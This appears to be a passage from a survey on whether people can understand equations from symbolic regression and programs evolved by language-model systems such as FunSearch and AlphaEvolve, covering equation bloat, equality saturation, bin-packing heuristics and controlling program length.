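Aldeia and colleagues reported 12 equations for physical and empirical laws. Four had 3 to 6 nodes, five had 8 to 16, and three had 21 to 29. These equations are probably shorter than usual, because the researchers chose them for being close to the accepted models.

Only the four shortest are within the range that Icke and Rosenberg's participants found easy. One of the longer equations, with 21 nodes, is for the light that hydrogen emits when its electron moves between two energy levels, n₁ and n₂:

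1.01 × e^(0.1 × e^(1.73n₁ − 1.31n₂)) − e^(−0.69n₁)

The equation has an R² of 1.00, and anyone with a calculator can evaluate it. But it nests one exponential inside another, and nobody could guess from that form that the accepted law depends on the difference between 1/n₁² and 1/n₂².

On everyday tables of data, equations are often longer, and Operon's could reach 50 symbols or more in the original SRBench. In *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, de França and Kronberger (2023) ran six systems on data from the formula 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴), which has 15 nodes. Some of the equations the systems returned had between 100 and 500 nodes. Virgolin and colleagues capped their search at 100 nodes because they considered anything longer definitely uninterpretable. They based this cap on judgement rather than measurement, but nothing in the human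 studies supports a higher one.

### Why equations bloat

Useless pieces survive partly because they can help the search. De França and Kronberger (2025), in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, give an example much like this one:

2x₁ + x₁ × (x₂/x₂ − 1)

The bracket equals zero, so the formula simplifies to 2x₁ and has the same error. A search that selects only on error does not favor removing the bracket. If a later mutation changes one x₂ to x₃, the bracket becomes x₃/x₂ − 1, which might be a useful new term. Padding therefore gives the search more places to make a change and lets it move through many versions of an equation without losing accuracy.

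Genetic programming can repeat much of its work. De França and Kronberger cite an earlier study in which up to 60% of the expressions it evaluated were equivalent to ones it had already tried, even though the expressions had fewer than 15 symbols. Size penalties, including PySR's penalty on sizes already common among its candidates, discourage padding, but they don't distinguish useless nodes from useful ones.

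Redundant constants are another cause. With the coefficients that Operon adds throughout an equation, several constants can end up doing the work of one. De França and Kronberger's 2023 paper includes an Operon equation with ten constants. With invented values for the constants, it looks like this:

1 + 2 × (3y × 2y) / (4 × 6/(1x × 2x) + 2y × 3y)

Multiplying the constants together gives 1 + 12y²/(6y² + 12/x²), which has four. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by 6 leaves three:

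1 + 2y² / (y² + 2/x²)

All three versions make identical predictions, but the individual constants in the long one mean nothing. Changing 3y × 2y to 6y × 1y leaves the predictions the same, so a scientist who took the 3 as the strength of some effect would be wrong. The extra constants also slow down the fitting, because infinitely many combinations fit equally well.

### Finding the shortest equivalent

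Simplifying an equation by computer sounds routine, but the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a, b, c and d are constants in

a × (bx + cy) / d

A program simplifying a(bx + cy)/d, where a, b, c and d are constants, gets (abx + acy)/d if it multiplies out the bracket first. It can then merge ab into one constant and ac into another, but it still has d and may have no rule that removes it. If it combines a and d first, it ends up with only two constants, one for x and one for y. Ordinary simplifiers replace the equation at each step, so they can't go back and try another order.

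Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version. It starts with the original equation and a list of rules, such as a + a = 2 × a. It applies every rule that fits and adds the new forms to a shared structure called an equality graph, which groups equivalent pieces together. For (1 × x) + x, the graph comes to include x + x and 2 × x. The program repeats this until the rules produce nothing new or it reaches a time limit, then picks the form with the lowest score. In the 2023 experiments, each constant added 5 to the score and every other node added 1, which favored forms with few constants.

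De França and Kronberger compared equality saturation with SymPy, a widely used algebra package, on equations from Operon, PySR and four other systems. Equality saturation removed up to half of the constants and never added any. The reductions were largest for Operon, PySR and EPLEX. Most simplified equations were within about one constant of the theoretical minimum, and simplifying an equation took 0.18 seconds on average.

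SymPy often made the equations worse. For one of the two test formulas, it added constants to the equations from most of the systems. SymPy was not designed to minimise constants, and a common algebraic step can add them. For example, multiplying out 2 × (x + y) gives 2x + 2y, which has two constants instead of one and seven nodes instead of five. Virgolin and colleagues also tried running SymPy during their search, but it took far too long, and simplifying the final formulas brought only small improvements.

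Simplification also affects benchmark results. Aldeia and colleagues made only trivial simplifications before counting nodes, because they considered SymPy unreliable. SRBench++ simplified equations with SymPy before counting. The two benchmarks could therefore report different sizes for the same equation.

Newer systems use equality graphs during the search itself. SymRegg, which de França and Kronberger introduced in 2025, records each equation it has tried along with equivalent forms, so it can avoid retesting an equation written differently. It also keeps the smallest form it finds. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) adds a similar record to genetic programming, and *EGG-SR* extends the idea to searches that use reinforcement learning or language models.

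The smallest form isn't always the easiest to follow. *EGG-SR* gives three versions of the same formula, which are equal when both variables are positive. The table lists the three versions and adds each one's size and its score from the survey equation, with logarithms again treated like other functions.

| Form | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| log(x₁² × x₂³) | 8 | 65.3 |
| log(x₁²) + log(x₂³) | 9 | 52.2 |
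| 2 log x₁ + 3 log x₂ | 9 | 68.0 |

The lower two equations have the same number of nodes, but their scores differ by almost 16 points because one has powers inside its logarithms. Users of equality saturation choose the measure to minimize, so a score like this could replace the node count.

### Pieces that are almost equal

Exact algebra can't help when the constants are slightly off. One task in SRBench++ had a hidden formula with the denominator

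0.2 × (x₁² + x₂²) + 1

Operon returned a similar formula, but its denominator was

(0.2x₁² + 1) × √(0.19x₂²/(0.2x₁² + 1) + 1) × √(0.21x₂²/(0.2x₁² + 1) + 1)

If 0.19 and 0.21 were both 0.2, the two square roots would be identical and their product would simplify to the true denominator. Because the constants differ by 0.02, an exact simplifier has to leave the equation as it is, though a person might notice that they nearly match.

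*Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2024) describes a way to shorten equations without a list of algebraic rules. The method runs each piece of an equation on the data and converts the outputs into a short string of ones and zeros. Each digit records whether a random weighted sum of the outputs is positive, so pieces with similar outputs usually get the same string. When two pieces get the same string, the method replaces the larger with the smaller. It rediscovered many of the standard algebraic rules from the data.

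*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes tests on six datasets in which searches with this method had equal or lower error than searches without it. The final equations were no shorter, but they had significantly fewer nonlinear functions and deep chains. A benchmark that counts only nodes would show no improvement, but the survey suggests people would find these equations easier to follow.

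The risk is that two pieces may match on the data but differ elsewhere. On data with only large values of x, for example, the method could reduce x² + log x to x². Exact simplification doesn't have this problem as long as it applies each rule only where its conditions hold.

### Do meaningful variables matter more than size?

The formula studies can't show whether familiar variables make an equation easier to follow, because neither showed people the same formula with and without them. Both deliberately used variables with no meaning. Icke and Rosenberg chose the letters t, u, x, y and z so that their results would not depend on any one field. A physicist could easily write down Newton's law of gravity after seeing it for ten seconds, but barely more than half of Icke and Rosenberg's participants could do the same with their nine-node formulas.

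Well-chosen variables can also make an equation shorter. Kepler's third law, P = a^1.5, has three nodes on the right-hand side, but it needs nine on the standardised scale that Aldeia and colleagues used. The extra constants come from the average and spread of the data for the sampled planets and have nothing to do with how planets move. Standardising often helps a search fit constants, but a reader then has to convert the equation back to see what it means.

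Units also help, because a computer can check them. An equality graph can store the units of each piece, so if x is in metres, it records x² as square metres. The search can then reject an equation that adds metres to seconds. This removes some meaningless equations, but it doesn't make a long equation easy to follow. The check is also weak if the search can give fitted constants any units, since multiplying seconds by a constant in metres per second gives metres.

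For short equations, knowing what the variables mean probably matters more than size. Astronomers can learn something from −0.94 log P, the three-node equation for pulsating stars, because they know that P is the star's period. With an unlabelled variable in place of P, the equation would get the same score but explain nothing. A 50-node equation whose operations are mostly ordinary arithmetic has more than 20 of them to keep track of, even for a reader who knows what every variable means. An expert might recognise individual terms but would probably need graphs and test calculations to find out how the whole equation behaves.

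## Can experts understand the programs that these systems produce?

Experts can usually follow an evolved program line by line, but they often have to run experiments on it to find out how it behaves and why it does well.

The claim that people can understand evolved programs goes back to the paper that introduced FunSearch, where Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". They meant that the programs are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That is a much lower standard than being able to predict what a program will do and explain why it works.

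### A symmetry in the code

Their best evidence comes from admissible sets, which help build large cap sets. Each vector in an admissible set is a list of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the vectors have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and either a 1 or a 2.

Good admissible sets give a lower bound on the cap set capacity, C. When the number of dimensions n is large, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ points. Mathematicians had proved that C is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch found a program that builds an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

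When the researchers read this program, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They then checked the vectors and found a symmetry. Rotating the three entries within any group always gives another vector in the set. For example, if a vector has 1, 2, 0 in one group, the set also contains the otherwise identical vectors with 0, 1, 2 and 2, 0, 1 in that group.

The researchers next restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. The 531,441 possible vectors with 12 entries fall into only 14,641 families whose members rotate into one another. Accepting or rejecting whole families leaves far fewer options to search, which let FunSearch handle longer vectors. A set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each raised the bound to 2.2202, so more than four-fifths of the total gain came after people had read the code. The researchers had found a useful pattern in it without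 explaining why a large admissible set should be symmetric.

### A packing rule that people can read

FunSearch's programs for bin packing are a harder test, because the program itself is the result. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rules for choosing a bin are simple. First fit uses the first bin with enough room, best fit uses the fullest bin with enough room, and worst fit uses the emptiest bin already in use.

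Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules that did much better than these on the kinds of items used in training. With 100,000 items from one distribution, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. Herrmann and Pallez, who study scheduling, then tried to work out how two of the evolved rules, which they call c12 and c14, achieve this.

The first rule, c12, is for bins with a capacity of 150 and items whose sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 100. It scores each bin only by the space that would be left after adding the item, then puts the item in the first bin with the highest score.

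| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| more than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and three bins have room for it. Adding the item would leave 6 units in the first bin, 15 in the second and 30 in the third, so the bins score 1, 0.97 and 0.99. The item goes into the first bin. Without that bin, it would go into the third, whereas best fit would put it in the second, which would have less space left over.

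The looser fit is better here because no item is smaller than 20 units. Putting the item in the second bin would leave a gap of 15 units that can never be filled. The third bin would still have 30 units left, enough for another small item, and the second bin would keep its 45 free units. About one item in ten is between 38 and 45 units and would fill that space almost completely.

Several of the scores have no effect. An empty bin is always available, and because no item is larger than 100, it always has at least 50 units left and scores 0.99. The program therefore never chooses a bin that scores between 0.9 and 0.98. Someone trying to understand why a gap of 12 scores less than a gap of 15 would find no reason.

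Herrmann and Pallez reduced c12 to two steps. If an item would leave less than about 7 units in some bin, the simplified version puts it in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. On 1,000 test problems with 500 items each, this version used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by only one bin in the rest. Both versions used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

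The two steps also explain when c12 does badly. It leaves bins partly empty for suitable items that may arrive later, which helps only if many more items are coming. With fewer than 90 items, best fit did better on average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main idea when they published the rule: it puts an item in the bin with the least room only if the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

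### A packing rule that people can't read

The other rule, c14, is for bins with a capacity of 100 and items that follow a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve. About four-fifths of the items are between 20 and 60 units. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, c14 first calculates

(b − 100)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

It then makes this number negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. So far the rule is fairly easy to follow. If the item would fill a bin exactly, that bin has a positive score and the rule chooses it. Otherwise an empty bin nearly always has the least negative score, so the rule would open a new bin for almost every item and pack very badly.

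The last line of the program prevents this in a strange way, by subtracting the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. The table shows what happens to an item of size 40 when three bins in use have 60, 45 and 70 units free and the next bin in the list is empty. The last two columns differ only in the order of the bins.

| Units free | Score before the last line | Final score, order 60, 45, 70, 100 | Final score, order 70, 45, 60, 100 |
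|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −42.3 | −42.3 | 34.6 |
| 45 | −76.9 | −34.6 | −51.3 |
| 70 | −25.6 | 51.3 | −25.6 |
| 100 (empty) | −6.4 | 19.2 | 35.9 |

The item goes into the bin with 70 units free under the first order and into the empty bin under the second, even though the same bins are available. A bin gets a high score if it is fairly empty or if the bin before it in the list is nearly full, and it's hard to see why a neighbour in the list should matter to good packing.

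Herrmann and Pallez gave up on reading the code and studied c14's behavior instead. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each of its choices with what worst fit would have done. When both rules put an item in a bin that already held something, they usually used the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would not have. In those cases, the bin worst fit would have used would generally have had less than about 20 units left after adding the item.

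They could then describe what c14 usually does. If an item fills a bin exactly, c14 uses that bin. If not, it uses the emptiest bin already in use, as long as more than about 20 units would be left. Otherwise, it opens a new bin. The threshold, which they set at 21 in their own version of the rule, isn't in the code. The description is also only approximate. Under this description, the item in the example would go in the bin with 70 units free for both orders, which is wrong for the second.

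The analysis took several rounds of experiments, and the paper includes only the successful ones. Herrmann and Pallez say they would have needed the same kind of work to understand a black-box algorithm. This is the most serious problem for FunSearch's claim, since the readable code didn't save them any of that work.

A written description of the program doesn't necessarily help either. Another system, EoH, evolves a plain-language summary alongside each program. The summary of its best bin packing rule lists a weighted average of how full a bin is, a "dynamic adjustment" and a term that shrinks exponentially, but doesn't explain why combining them packs bins well. Herrmann and Pallez found the rule largely hard to explain.

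### A simpler rule with two numbers

Although c12 and c14 look completely different, Herrmann and Pallez concluded that they work for the same reason. Both accept a tight fit, avoid medium-sized gaps that few items can fill, and otherwise leave plenty of room. The researchers turned this into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
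2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least b units left, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For the items c12 was evolved on, the best values were a = 5 and b = 24, with first fit in the second step. This rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average. In the earlier example it would skip the bin with 6 units left, because 6 is more than a, and use the one with 30 left. For c14's items, the best values were a = 1 and b = 21, with worst fit in the second step, and the rule used 0.12% fewer bins than c14.

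The 0.12% margin is close to a tie, especially since Herrmann and Pallez picked a and b by trying many combinations on items of the same kind. But many other combinations did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. All their experiments, including the search for a and b, took a few minutes on a laptop, which is far less computing than a FunSearch run needs. Anyone can adapt the rule to new items by changing two numbers, but it has the same weakness as c12 and c14 when there are few items.

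### Did the evolved programs supply the idea?

Herrmann and Pallez found their rule by studying FunSearch's programs. One could object that this is how Romera-Paredes and colleagues said the process would work, with experts examining an evolved program and using it to find something better.

Herrmann and Pallez partly accept this. They say their study seems to support that process, and that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find one. But they see that knowledge as a head start rather than an insight from the programs, because the pattern was not written in the code and they found it only through their experiments.

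That is true of c14 but not really of c12, because people could get a useful idea from c12 by reading it. Its code contains the thresholds of 7 and 21, and anyone who notices that an empty bin always scores 0.99 can work out the two-step version without running anything. The new rule is that two-step version with adjustable thresholds. c14 showed that a better rule was possible, but a neural network with the same performance could have shown that too.

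The idea's value is uncertain. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on bin packing with these distributions, so FunSearch had not beaten experts at a problem they had worked on for years. Best fit was also easy to beat because it ignores the distribution of item sizes, which the evolved rules had trained on. Although more than 700 papers had cited the FunSearch paper by October 2025, Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on its packing rules; later researchers mostly evolved new ones.

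### Predicting where a rule will fail

Someone who understands a rule should be able to say where it will stop working. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved packing rules and five traditional ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, most of them very different from the problems used in training. Best fit came first overall and c12 came second. c14 came last on every dataset. On average, it used 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

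A reader could have predicted c12's decent result from its code. Its thresholds are fixed numbers of units, and many of the new problems had bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more. In bins that large, an item rarely leaves a gap of 21 units or less, so nearly every bin scores 0.99 and c12 uses the first one with room. It therefore behaves almost identically to first fit, which is a reasonable rule for most items.

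c14's collapse would have been much harder to predict. One of the 12 datasets even used a Weibull distribution, though with different settings, and c14 still came last on it. Sim and colleagues retuned the numbers in the evolved rules' code, but this improved c14's average by less than 1%. A company that adopted c14 for its excellent results on one kind of item could end up using twice as many bins when its items changed, with no warning in the code.

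### Three experts review a routing program

Evolved programs can be much easier to read than c14. *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) evolved programs for planning delivery routes. Its system repeatedly removes some customers from the current routes and puts them back one at a time, each in the available place that adds the least distance. A language model writes only two functions, one that chooses which customers to remove and one that decides the order in which to put them back. With 1,000 or 2,000 customers, the resulting solutions were on average 0.1% to 0.3% better than those of SISRs, a leading hand-designed method.

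Three experts with 18, 15 and 8 years of experience in writing such methods reviewed the best program for each of three routing problems. They found the code well structured and easy to read and maintain, and one called the first program "surprisingly well-written". Most of the ideas were familiar to them, though some combinations looked new.

But the experts read a cleaned-up version of the evolved code. During the search, the system prompts the language model to leave out comments, to save time and money. Hottung and colleagues then had a language model add comments, split the code into clearer functions and remove needlessly complicated uses of random numbers, and they checked that the new version performed just as well. The experts thought the comments helped a great deal. This is an easy way to make programs more readable, but it means the review provides little evidence about how well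 experts can understand raw evolved code.

The experts were also supposed to assess whether they knew why the code works well. One of them described the second program as interpretable, but none explained why these programs beat SISRs, and Hottung and colleagues say they can't fully answer that question. The description of what the code does is also tentative in places. For example, one method of choosing customers tries to expand a section of a route, "as best as we can determine". All three experts were co-authors of the paper. Hottung and colleagues say the review is not a scientific study and does not show how well language models write such programs in general.

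The researchers removed one part of a program at a time and ran the program without it. The table shows some results for the first program, which plans routes for vehicles with limited capacity.

| Part removed | Change in total distance |
|---|---|
| Removing customers who are close to each other | +2.8% |
| Removing a section of a route | +0.04% |
| Putting customers back in order of distance from the depot | +0.13% |
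| Putting customers back according to how close they are to the others removed | +0.01% |
| Putting customers back in order of demand | no significant change |
| Putting customers back in a chain, each followed by its nearest neighbour | −0.01% |

A single part accounts for most of the effect, and the program did very slightly better without the last part. The program for deliveries with time windows has ten ways of ordering customers, and only one made a significant difference by itself. One expert had singled out a different ordering, a weighted mix of five properties, as possibly new and well motivated, but removing it had no measurable effect. The program picks among the ten at random, so losing any one should matter little, but the expert still could not have known from the code which one was important.

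### Programs that search and programs that give a rule

In mathematics, people can choose what kind of program to evolve, and the choice affects how much they learn. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Terence Tao and three coauthors, describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In search mode, the evolved programs search for one good object, as they did in the matrix multiplication work. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that has to produce a good object for any given size.

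The mathematicians say that programs from search mode are not easy to interpret, and they used this mode when they didn't need to interpret the programs. They could still study the objects that the programs found. One of these objects, found for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a separate paper by Tao.

Generalizer mode is harder for AlphaEvolve, but it produced some of the results the mathematicians found most exciting. One concerns Kakeya sets. Take a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and the arithmetic wraps around, as it does for cap sets. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and the resulting set has

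p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points, which is enough to include a line in each of the 31 directions.

The mathematicians gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived this formula and wrote a proof that the rule always works. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. So a readable program can also be useful to other AI systems, which may be able to explain it to people. The gain in size was small because earlier work already had the first two terms of the formula.

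The four-dimensional case took more human effort to understand. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. When they examined AlphaEvolve's construction more closely, they found that it differed from a published one only in a small part of the space. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the published construction.

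The mathematicians learned most from AlphaEvolve's rule for building Nikodym sets, which they later replaced. A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that even Deep Think struggled to analyse. As with c12, the mathematicians improved on the program once they had worked out its main idea. They used simpler surfaces and added some ideas from probability, and their version beat both AlphaEvolve's and the best construction known before.

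The mathematicians also found a way to get more interpretable programs. When they wanted a general rule, they showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small sizes. This seemed to them to push it towards more basic ideas, and the resulting programs worked better on larger sizes.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the objection to Herrmann and Pallez's rule. On a two-dimensional Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only fairly large sets. When the mathematicians told it that much smaller ones were possible, without saying how to build them, it soon found sets close to that size and eventually matched it. Being told that a better answer exists can evidently help a program search a lot, as it can help people.

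### Editing an evolved program by hand

People sometimes understand a program well enough to improve it without being able to explain its results. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) made this easier by dividing each program into three functions. One creates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one disturbs a solution so the search can escape a dead end. A fixed loop then repeatedly disturbs and improves the best solution.

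The researchers tested this on packing regular hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The search evolved a program for 11 hexagons that set a record, with an outer side length of 3.9245 compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The same program set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. A program from an ordinary search, without the three functions, produced overlapping hexagons when they tried it on 12.

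A human expert then made three small changes to the evolved program. The expert replaced its standard optimisation method with one better suited to strict geometric limits, made the early penalties for overlapping hexagons milder, and let the program run longer with looser bounds on the variables. The edited program set further records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. For 23, it reduced the side from 5.4848 to 5.4000, beating the previous best of about 5.413.

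The expert also edited a program for the second autocorrelation inequality, which involves finding a function that maximizes a certain ratio. AlphaEvolve's best function had 50,000 steps and a ratio of 0.96102. The expert saw that improving the ratio would require a much finer function and changed the program to allow up to 1.6 million steps. They also removed a line that would have erased very small steps, and again let the program run longer. Starting from AlphaEvolve's function, the edited program reached 0.96258.

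Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make similar small edits to the hexagon program. Its suggestions sounded plausible but worsened the best result for 11 hexagons, increasing the side length from 3.9245 to 3.9270. Newer models may do better, particularly if they can test their edits.

Kravatskiy and colleagues say that the three functions make programs easier to interpret, but they didn't test this by giving both kinds of program to other readers. The successful edits are still good evidence that an expert could tell what each part of the program was for and where it was limiting the search. None of the edits required knowing why a particular arrangement of hexagons is so compact.

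## Do evolved programs get harder to read as the search goes on?

Evolved programs often get longer during a search, but how much longer depends on the task, the starting program and whether the search penalises length. Much of the new code is adjusted constants and reworked old lines. In the best-measured experiment, a simple check on length shortened programs by nearly half or more without lowering their scores.

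### How much do programs grow?

In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in programs written by language models. The programs looked for the lowest point of an unknown function, packed items into bins, or guided a search for short routes through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). Some came from LLaMEA, which evolves whole algorithms one change at a time, and others from EoH, which evolves short functions in a small population. Programs tended to get longer over a run, especially when LLaMEA used GPT-4o.

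More complex programs scored better on the function and packing tasks but worse on the route task. This doesn't show that complexity helped on the first two tasks, because scores and complexity would also rise together if the search improved its programs while adding useless code. The pattern also varied with the language model. On the function task, more deeply nested programs scored better with GPT-4-Turbo but worse with GPT-4o, though there were only a few runs of each.

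*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests. In the median run on a mathematical task, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numbers written into it. On the contest problems, neither the length nor the count of numbers changed much.

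Part of the difference arises because the starting programs for the contest problems were already large. Adding 30 lines makes a 90-line program a third longer but a 900-line program only 3% longer. The models also more often added a new component while keeping the old ones on the mathematical tasks. A contest program that hasn't grown may still be hard to read because it was long to begin with.

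Each EvoTrace run lasted only 100 iterations, so the study can't show what happens in a run like Klarna's, which went through nearly 6,000 programs. Longer runs may well produce more growth. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evolved rules for choosing parents in symbolic regression, with about 400 programs per run. When nothing limited its length, the code kept growing, and the best programs had a median of 80 to 222 lines, depending on the model and the prompt.

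All these studies use a program's size to estimate how hard it is to read, which can mislead. The packing rule c14 is only a few lines long, yet the experts who studied it gave up trying to understand it.

### What fills the extra lines?

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort about 10,500 edits into nine types, and many edits fell into more than one. The most common type was tuning a constant. In one run, the search changed the cooling rate in a simulated annealing program from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Four iterations later it restored the old value, then deleted it again and restored it once more.

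In the median run, about 30% of the lines the search added were ones it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five iterations before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the lines as identical copies, but according to their appendix, the count also includes old lines with changed numbers, comments or spacing. Some of the 30% is therefore tuning rather than pure repetition.

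The way a model submits its changes affects how much of the changed code is old lines with new numbers. On one contest problem, the share was 20% when a DeepSeek model submitted edits, but only 2% when the same model wrote out the whole program each time.

The edits most likely to raise the score were much rarer than tuning. Compared with other edits, those that added or removed an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds of improving the score. The odds were 1.61 times as high for edits that made the program more efficient and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. Only 104 edits involved a library, and 1,075 replaced a core part. One of the core replacements made a program choose a graph size directly with a formula instead of testing many possible sizes. Someone looking for the idea in that program would want to find this edit, but nothing in the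 final code distinguishes it from the tuning around it.

### Tuning an earlier program

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from better constants. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out adjustable numbers in each, usually about six. They then tried 24 settings of these numbers, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. They chose the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

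Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Among 15 programs from mathematical tasks, 13 matched or beat the best score from the entire run after tuning. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, evolution reached 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the run reached 0.886.

On mathematical tasks, the main idea is often in place well before the run ends, so a reader may do better to start with a shorter program from the middle of the run. The history is also short enough to read. The best program was six steps from the starting program in the median mathematical run, and four in the median contest run. Reading those changes in order could be easier than working out the final program all at once.

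Many details of the final program are accidental. The researchers took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original's score. Readers therefore can't assume every line is there for a good reason. Comparing several of these alternative programs might show which parts matter, since the important ones should recur.

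Other changes help only on the tests used in the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 contest results on hidden tests, and in nine the hidden score had fallen while the public score rose. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. A person could spend a long time looking for the principle behind a change that only suits the public tests.

### Returning to the same few forms

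Language models tend to repeat themselves even when no score is involved. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model change a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid change. The programs steered an agent around a grid, with rules such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". To compare their structure, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the conditions and loops but ignores the particular directions and actions, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" leaves it the same.

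Over 300 changes, the median run visited only about ten skeletons, while random mutation as used in genetic programming visited about 143. The wording of the prompt had a large and unpredictable effect. The prompt "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7. Models that reasoned before answering repeated themselves less, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 skeletons in one run.

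Familiar forms may be easier to read, but a search that relies on them tries fewer new ideas. The model in the experiment kept returning to the same ten forms, so its program couldn't keep getting longer. The growth of programs in real searches therefore probably comes from asking for higher scores and keeping whatever achieves them. This is tentative, because the experiment used a tiny programming language and no scores, and richer languages may behave differently.

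### Asking for shorter programs

The most direct remedy is to ask for short code and favour shorter programs. Zhang and colleagues told the language model to write at most 30 lines and chose which programs survived by length as well as score. The table compares runs with and without these two measures. The score is the average R² of the equations that a symbolic regression system found using the evolved rule. In half the comparisons, the prompt also included expert advice about what a good rule should do, such as keeping the population varied.

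| Model and prompt | Score, no length control | Score, length control | Lines, no length control | Lines, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 0.84 | 0.84 | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 124 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 222 | 41 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 0.80 | 0.81 | 211 | 36 |

Controlling length made the programs 46% to 83% shorter and left the scores almost unchanged. Most figures are medians of three runs, but the 222-line figure comes from a single run, so the exact reductions are uncertain. The median program was still longer than 30 lines in every row. The models' programs evidently sometimes exceeded the limit, which is why Zhang and colleagues also selected for length.

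The full system's best rule, Omni, is simple enough to describe in words. It picks one parent equation that is very accurate on a small part of the data, then a second whose errors differ as much as possible from the first's. When choosing the second parent, it also penalizes size, more heavily as the search goes on. In tests on 116 SRBench datasets, Omni led to significantly more accurate equations than DALex, the strongest hand-designed rule, on 43 and less accurate ones on 13. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether other people find the shorter programs easier to understand.

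### Scoring more than one goal

Zhang and colleagues chose survivors with a method from MEoH, a system that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*. The method penalizes a program for every other program that beats it on both goals, and the penalty is larger when the two programs' code is more alike.

Suppose program A scores 0.86 with 40 lines, B scores 0.85 with 60 lines, and C scores 0.84 with 90 lines. A beats B on both score and length, and their code is 90% alike, so B's penalty is 0.9. A and B both beat C, but C's code is only 30% like A's and 20% like B's, so its penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If there is room for two programs, the method keeps A and C, even though C is the longest and scores lowest. Because the method can keep a program for being unusual as well as for being short, it doesn't always favour the one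 that is easiest to read.

MEoH's second goal was running time rather than length. On packing problems with the same bin size as in the search, its best program used 0.71% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 0.56% for EoH's, but it took an average of 20 seconds, compared with 170 for EoH's. A faster program isn't necessarily easier to read, though. Yao and colleagues mention readability as a goal that these searches often neglect, but their main experiments don't measure it.

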